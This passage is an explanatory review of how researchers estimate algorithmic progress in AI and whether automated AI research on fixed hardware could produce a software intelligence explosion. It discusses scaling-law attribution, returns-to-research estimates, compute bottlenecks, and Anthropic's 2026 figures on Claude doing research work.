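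### Why bigger budgets and better methods are hard to separate

Ho and colleagues could not observe algorithmic progress directly, so they inferred it from the improvement that larger models and more data did not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this unexplained improvement to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital. Any error in estimating compute's contribution therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

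Suppose developers increase training compute 1,000-fold over several years while also adopting better methods, and the loss falls by 40 percent. If the exponent in the scaling law is 0.05, compute alone explains a fall of 29 percent, and the better methods must have been equivalent to another 27-fold increase in compute. If the exponent is 0.07, compute explains a fall of 38 percent, and the methods were equivalent to only a 1.5-fold increase. Determining the exponent requires models that differ in size but use the same methods. Most of the large models in the historical record are also recent, so they have better methods as well as more compute.

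Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose their budgets after seeing how good their methods are, which can also bias the estimates. If the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most data, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a laboratory with excellent methods might need less data to beat its rivals, in which case the equation underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

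Whitfill tested this with simulated results based on the real dates and dataset sizes in the sample. He set the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The usual calculation gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

Whitfill suspected that Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress was too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that they overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold. They attributed the gap to the range of model sizes in their sample, and Whitfill called his own figure a first-pass estimate. The ninefold figure seems too large, because it would lengthen the time for the compute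 required to halve from 8.4 months to more than six years. When Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the loss of three older ones, the compute required had halved every 6 to 15 months.

Whitfill preferred to address this with experiments that change the compute or the algorithm separately. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old and new designs at several sizes to compare them. They attributed most of the gains they could reconstruct to methods whose advantage depends on scale.

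## 2025 and 2026: why the gains from better algorithms depend on compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency reported by Ho and colleagues to particular inventions. At the sizes they tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to appear only in much larger training runs, which makes it hard to credit to software alone.

### Removing one improvement at a time

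Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer and replaced its parts with older versions, one at a time, a method called ablation. For each part, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested the activation function (the rule for how strongly an artificial neuron responds), the method of tracking word order, the normalisation that keeps numbers inside the network from growing or shrinking too far, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, and the schedule that sets the size of those adjustments.

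Most of the newer parts saved less than a factor of two. Normalisation and the optimiser helped most, and the choice between common schedules hardly mattered. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7. A model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older network, a third less than predicted on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore probably overestimate the total.

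Some improvements didn't suit this kind of test, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures for them from other research. They used gains of about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times larger.

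### Gains that grow with the budget

The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The researchers estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, the year it came out.

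A small difference between two scaling laws can produce this pattern. Suppose an old design and a new one perform equally well at some starting budget, and C is compute measured in multiples of that budget. If the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.08) for the old design and as C^(−0.10) for the new one, the new design needs only C^0.8 to match the old one at C, so its compute-equivalent gain is C^0.2. The gain is about 4 at 1,000 times the starting budget and about 16 at a million times, even if nobody has improved the new design.

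Most refinements of the transformer since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every model size. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of them and scaled up the stripped-down model alongside the modern one, their scaling curves had almost the same slope. By contrast, switching to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data saves a larger proportion on larger budgets, as Ho and colleagues had also calculated.

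Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute level they used for 2023. At that level, the switch from LSTMs to transformers multiplies efficiency by 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7, and all the changes that don't depend on scale together by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or many small inventions might explain the difference.

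The main weakness is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest model had about 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the Chinchilla proportion, would take about 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold over a further factor of 100,000. Over that range, small errors in the exponents have large effects. In the example above, raising the new design's exponent from 0.10 to 0.11 increases its gain at a million times the starting budget from 16 to 43, and lowering it to 0.09 cuts the gain to 5. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent either way and found that the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain. That conclusion is firmer than the total, which was 6,930 in earlier figures that appear in an online comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*.

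The commenter thought the match with 22,000 was too good, and pointed out that the experiments measured loss on pre-training text, while better data may help more with the tasks people care about. Patel and Han did test their models on tasks, and found a larger gain from data than from model recipes. The LSTMs may also have needed better tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and few did the same for LSTMs.

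If most of the gain depends on scale, developers with small budgets have seen much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. Finding new methods also takes hardware, because a method that works very well at scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test.

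Patel and Han suggest another way model research depends on compute. As networks grow, the signals that adjust their weights can explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow. Much of the research on model design removed such obstacles. Its main benefit may have been to make larger amounts of compute usable, and a comparison at a small, fixed amount of compute measures little of that benefit.

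The results also complicate the claim that progress is gradual. The switch from LSTMs to transformers supplies 72 percent of the reconstructed gain, but its benefit grew over several years because compute budgets grew. If someone had discovered the transformer only in 2023, the whole 352-fold gain would have been available at once. That is more than five years of progress at the average rate Ho and colleagues estimated. A similar discovery today could have a sudden effect because the hardware to exploit it already exists.

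### Fast against one method, absent against another

Once gains depend on scale, the speed of progress also depends on the method one compares with. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes nothing except the compute, which grows about 4.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year. Relative to an ordinary transformer, which uses its whole network for every token, it stays at 2. The starting value of 100 in this table is arbitrary:

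| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

Both comparisons are correct, although the laboratory has invented nothing in three years. A fast trend measured against an old method therefore doesn't show that current methods are still improving. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If so, this distortion would be small in their own figures and in forecasts of self-improvement that rely on them.

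### The Rosetta Stone estimate

Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone paper, from December 2025, estimates progress from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks are informative only for a short time, because early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right. To compare models that never took the same tests, the researchers placed models and benchmarks on a single scale:

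score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models took both tests, because the other models' results show which test is harder and by how much.

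The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set D at 0 and α at 1 for the WinoGrande benchmark. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the formula predicts that they score 83 and 93 percent on WinoGrande. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To separate better methods from more compute, they needed to know how much capability rises when only compute changes. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe but differ in size. Within a family, C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. The average value of k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

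e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

By the same figures, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half of the total improvement.

The estimate of k rests on only twelve models. The first Llama family implies a fivefold gain each year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Together, their uncertainty ranges run from no gain to a 50-fold gain. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that k stays the same as methods improve, so that a better method helps equally at every compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on this assumption. Epoch AI later warned that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change the results by nearly a factor of ten.

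### Software's share under different estimates

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and better software multiplies effective compute by a further factor of s a year, software's share of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, is log s / (log 4 + log s).

| Yearly gain from software | Where the figure comes from | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 35 percent |
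| 3 | A common round number | 44 percent |
| 6 | Epoch AI, central estimate | 56 percent |
| 20 | Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 only | 68 percent |

Software supplies more than half of the combined gain if its yearly gain is larger than compute's, which is 4 here. The Rosetta Stone data are consistent with software gains both above and below 4.

The shares also depend on whether a method's added benefit counts as software or hardware progress when it comes only from larger compute budgets. Suppose software seems to improve threefold a year, but a factor of 1.63 of that comes from running an unchanged method on more compute, as in the LSTM column of the earlier table. If that factor counts as hardware, software's share falls from 44 to 25 percent.

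### What Anthropic disclosed

Laboratories know how much compute they used, but outsiders have to estimate it from scattered public information. When Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithms had dominated recent progress, he disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any one training run.

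These figures give the software claim limited support. They include training after pre-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic didn't simply move the compute to a later stage. But a reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figures cover only "most" models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Anthropic may also be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

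Kaplan also compared models' pre-training loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Studies that measure progress by pre-training loss miss these improvements. The improvements still depend on hardware, because reinforcement learning takes compute and reasoning models use more of it for each answer.

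A final training run is a small part of a laboratory's computing, so Kaplan can call compute perhaps the most important resource for research without contradicting himself. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers and for research, including experiments and synthetic data.

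Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, each in a run one hundredth the size of its final one. Together, the tests use ten times as much compute as the final run. If they lead to a method that cuts the compute needed to train the next model by three quarters, that model's training record will show a better algorithm and less compute, but the laboratory still needed the hardware to find the method. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, halving the compute for experiments with the same researchers would slow software progress by about 27 percent.

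### Chinese laboratories as a test

Chinese laboratories offer a rough test of whether artificial general intelligence is mainly a software problem, because they have good researchers but fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones.

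This is weaker evidence for software than it seems, because when the whole field is improving quickly, even a large compute gap amounts to a fairly short delay. If effective compute at the frontier grows 24-fold a year (fourfold from hardware and sixfold from algorithms), a laboratory with equally good methods and 7 percent of the compute is ln(1/0.07) / ln 24 ≈ 0.84 years behind, or about ten months. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, the delay is about 13 months. A lag of several months therefore suggests that Chinese methods are about as good as the leaders', or somewhat better, but not that hardware has stopped mattering. Two data centres are also a poor guide to how much compute each country's laboratories can use, especially since Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

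A follower can also acquire good methods without discovering them. It can read what other laboratories publish and avoid paying for their failed experiments. It can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from compute that another company bought. Figures in DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on its V3 model imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, a thirtieth of 10^26. But DeepSeek's published cost excludes its earlier research and experiments, where a shortage of chips would most slow the search for new methods.

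Catching up may take much less compute than leading. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 each year. One critic objected that the figure depends on starting from models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the critic expected a result close to earlier estimates. A Chinese laboratory that took the lead with a fraction of the compute would be much better evidence that AGI is mainly a software problem, because it would have no stronger model to copy. None had done so by December 2026.

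## 2023 to 2026: whether software could keep improving itself on fixed hardware

Chinese laboratories are short of chips, but their supply still grows every year. A harder test of the software claim is whether AI could keep improving if hardware stopped growing. Suppose AI systems take over all AI research on the day a laboratory installs its last chip. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then improve the software again. This loop could keep speeding up, which would be a software intelligence explosion, or each round could take longer than the last.

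### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate how progress could slow down or speed up in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. In their example, the hardware can run one AI researcher at first, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in six weeks. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before.

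The outcome depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles once. To double software, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. Twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

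times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives these results:

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for a 1,000-fold gain | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years | No limit |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3.1 years | 55 months |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 1.7 years | 20 months |

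At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.891 times as long as the last, so even an endless series that starts with a 6-month doubling would take only 6 / (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. Software can't double forever on the same chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this to happen just above human level. They expect the first systems that can do all AI research to need far more computation for training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

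This is the equation dy/dt = y^p from the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, with p = 2 − 1/r. Writing it in terms of r is useful because researchers can try to measure r.

Crossing the threshold of r = 1 makes little difference at first. After two years, software is 16 times as efficient if r is 1 and about 32 times if r is 1.2. The starting pace can matter more. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling takes one month, because the hardware that trains a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in less than a year before progress fades. A low-level superintelligence needs only a modest gain over human level, so it could arrive this way without any explosion.

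The fast start is uncertain. Eth and Davidson note that the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

They also think an explosion is more likely if automated research arrives early, because researchers will have used up fewer of the easy improvements. Shulman and Sandberg had associated early arrival with a slow start, because there would be little spare hardware. Both effects could be real, and they would work against each other.

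### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that this estimate can be very inaccurate. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, grew by 55 percent a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 percent, which gives an r of about 2.4. A fuller statistical model, which used 255 measurements and allowed for sudden jumps, gave 0.83. The simple ratio is reliable only when both quantities have been growing steadily for a long time.

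Their estimates for five kinds of software were:

| Field | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals, and only the one for SAT lies entirely above 1. Chess has by far the best data. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress, and they measured research effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. The SAT figure is weaker still, because they inferred its rate of progress from a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

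The chess figure has a different drawback. It measures research effort by the number of tests that computers completed each day, so it may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to extra researchers.

Eth and Davidson started from the estimate for computer vision. They thought that counting improvements made after training and ways to run models faster might up to double r, and that counting new abilities would perhaps double it again. This gave them a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. These adjustments are reasonable guesses, but they are large enough to change whether the estimate predicts an explosion.

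### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

The last adjustment accounts for researchers' need for compute to test their ideas. Greenblatt's formula for research output, labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45, shows how much this could matter, if one treats its exponents as illustrative. When software doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles but experiment compute stays the same, so research output rises only by a factor of 2^0.55. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At r = 1.2, doublings would get shorter without this adjustment, but with it each one takes 22 percent longer than the one before. At r = 2, doublings still get shorter, but the infinite series of doublings takes almost 15 years in total instead of 20 months. Of the five estimates in the table, only the one for SAT is above 1.8.

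The threshold goes back to 1 if better algorithms reduce the computation needed for each experiment as fast as they reduce the computation needed to run each AI researcher. If both need half as much, a laboratory can run twice as many of each on the same chips. If the number of experiments grows only half as fast as efficiency on a logarithmic scale, the threshold is about 1.3.

Which of these cases is realistic depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can test an idea on a model as capable as GPT-3, they benefit directly when such a model takes less compute to train, perhaps eventually little enough for a laptop. They don't benefit in the same way if they need to know how the idea will work in their laboratory's largest training run. Laboratories usually use efficiency gains to train a better model with the same amount of compute, so a test at nearly full size still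 occupies a large part of their chips.

Eth and Davidson think small tests could often replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known method will scale is easier than choosing among new ones, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some of the best methods look unimpressive in small tests.

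AI researchers might also waste less compute than people do, by catching bugs before experiments start and stopping experiments once the results are clear. That would speed up progress, but a one-time saving would not lower the threshold. The threshold would fall only if experiments kept needing less compute as the software improved.

### Whether more researchers can stand in for compute

Greenblatt's formula also assumes that extra labour never stops helping, because every doubling of the workforce raises output by the same proportion. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, research instead approaches a maximum speed. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with the formula

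speed = (0.5 × compute^(−0.2) + 0.5 × labour^(−0.2))^(−5).

If compute stays fixed, a thousand times as much labour makes research about 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 24 times as fast. No amount of labour can make it more than 32 times as fast. This limit rules out a lasting explosion, but even a tenfold speedup would feel sudden.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Enough labour can make up for fixed compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, as in Davidson's example, where it is 0.83, fixed compute puts a ceiling on output however much labour is added.

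Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of compute and people as relative prices changed. They estimated each company's staff, wages, compute and compute prices for years between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations.

Their first calculation gave σ = 2.58, meaning that compute and labour can easily replace each other. The second used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models as the input, and gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

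The results differ because the price of computation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Suppose the price of a unit of computation halves while the largest training runs come to use ten times as much computation. A full-scale experiment then costs five times as much. If a company starts spending a larger share of its budget on computation, it may be buying more because the unit price fell, or it may be paying more for full-scale experiments it can't do without.

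The data are too weak to decide between these explanations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second calculation, this meant assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first result is also uncertain, because σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

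Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware is implausible. It would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. But this conclusion also depends on how much compute each experiment needs. If better software multiplies the number of experiments as fast as the number of AI researchers, neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and σ no longer matters.

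### Tadepalli's two conditions

Another weakness of the basic model is its assumption that enough poor researchers can replace a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

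Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, divides AI research into many tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of compute. In the model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit how fast research can go. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, even with unlimited compute, research becomes at most about 6 times as fast with an AI that can do half of the tasks, and at most about 370 times as fast with one that can do 90 percent. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so total AI labour doesn't grow.

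Each condition has its own r, and both values have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how many hours a skilled person needs, that AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that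 only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This assumes that the lengths of real research tasks follow the same pattern as those of the test tasks.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence:

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49 percent |
| Capability only | 37 percent |
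| Efficiency only | 7 percent |
| Neither | 7 percent |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this growth differ more than tenfold on a logarithmic scale. One estimate, based on prices for running open models, is that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, while the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale grew by about 9 percent a year. At 9 percent, the efficiency return would be about 0.1.

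The model also leaves out the compute that laboratories need for training and experiments. If Greenblatt's exponents were right and experiments continued to need as much compute, both returns would have to exceed 1.8. The capability return would still be high enough, but an efficiency return of 1.07 would be far too low. Tadepalli's table of earlier estimates includes one for language models from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and at 1.89 it would be just high enough.

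Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also counts an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only a more efficient worker.

### What past progress owed to growing compute

A different calculation suggests that AI wasn't yet improving itself fast enough to sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. At that return, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up after a rise of 16 points, which works out at 9 percent a point and is probably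 an overestimate. The speed-up needed over those 16 points was about ninefold. However, the effect seems to be growing, and an average over 16 points doesn't show how large it was for the latest ones.

The same paper describes how a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose two steps in building a model cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down until AI could improve the other step too.

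All these calculations use past rates of algorithmic progress, which include gains from scale-dependent methods that appeared only because compute was growing. AI researchers with fixed hardware wouldn't get those gains, so an r estimated from past progress may be too high. An extreme version of this objection, which the paper sets out in an appendix, is

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, improving A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms achieve nothing until someone adds more compute.

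The appendix also gives a reason software might keep improving on fixed hardware. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger ones. If hardware stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of the compute they had, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

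Davidson replied to the objection in November 2026. He agreed that scale-dependent methods make an explosion less likely, but thought the effect was probably small if companies measure their progress as often as he guesses. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. To estimate r fairly, the company should instead train a model with the new methods on 10^25 FLOP and work out how much compute the old methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient.

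That correction is small compared with the uncertainty in r, but it could still decide the outcome by moving r below 1. On a logarithmic scale, it removes about a quarter of the gain, which would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson's reply covers only the companies' own measurements. Most published estimates of r could be much further off, because they compare methods from many years apart and compute grew enormously in between. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed to make the correction.

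Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependent algorithms can support a plausible argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. But they clearly make the older estimates of r less trustworthy.

### How sudden an explosion could be

Even if r is high enough, training each new model takes time. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks to three months after a little over two years. If every new model still takes three months to train, progress can't keep speeding up unless each round of training brings a larger improvement than the last.

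Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because laboratories can use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut its runs to a third of their length and still train models with ten times as much effective compute. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, don't require a new model at all.

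Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guess there is about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten. Three years of progress might be enough to get from human level to a low-level superintelligence. In that case, the takeoff would be fast even if each improvement was small.

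However, faster progress in AI research might not carry over to most other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that help design algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. An AI can test within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster, but may need years to find out whether a business strategy worked. AI systems could therefore become far better than people at programming and mathematics while improving slowly elsewhere. In that case, they would not yet be a low-level superintelligence.

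## 2025 and 2026: how much AI has sped up AI research

By 2026, part of this loop was running inside AI companies. A researcher picks a question, and an AI agent writes the code, runs the experiment and analyses the results. The researcher decides whether to believe them and what to try next. Useful findings go into the next model, which then does more of the work. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its own research work AI does.

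### What agents do and what people still do

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers now often give Claude a goal and let it choose the method. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. It took about two hours to do what would normally have taken a person two or three days.

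Claude is also good at running experiments once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run is unlikely to speed up 52-fold.

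In a longer test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

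People still make most of the decisions about what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51 percent. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, it also found their research judgement weak.

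In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their compute. On the first measure, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Claude writes a far larger share of the company's code.

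### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

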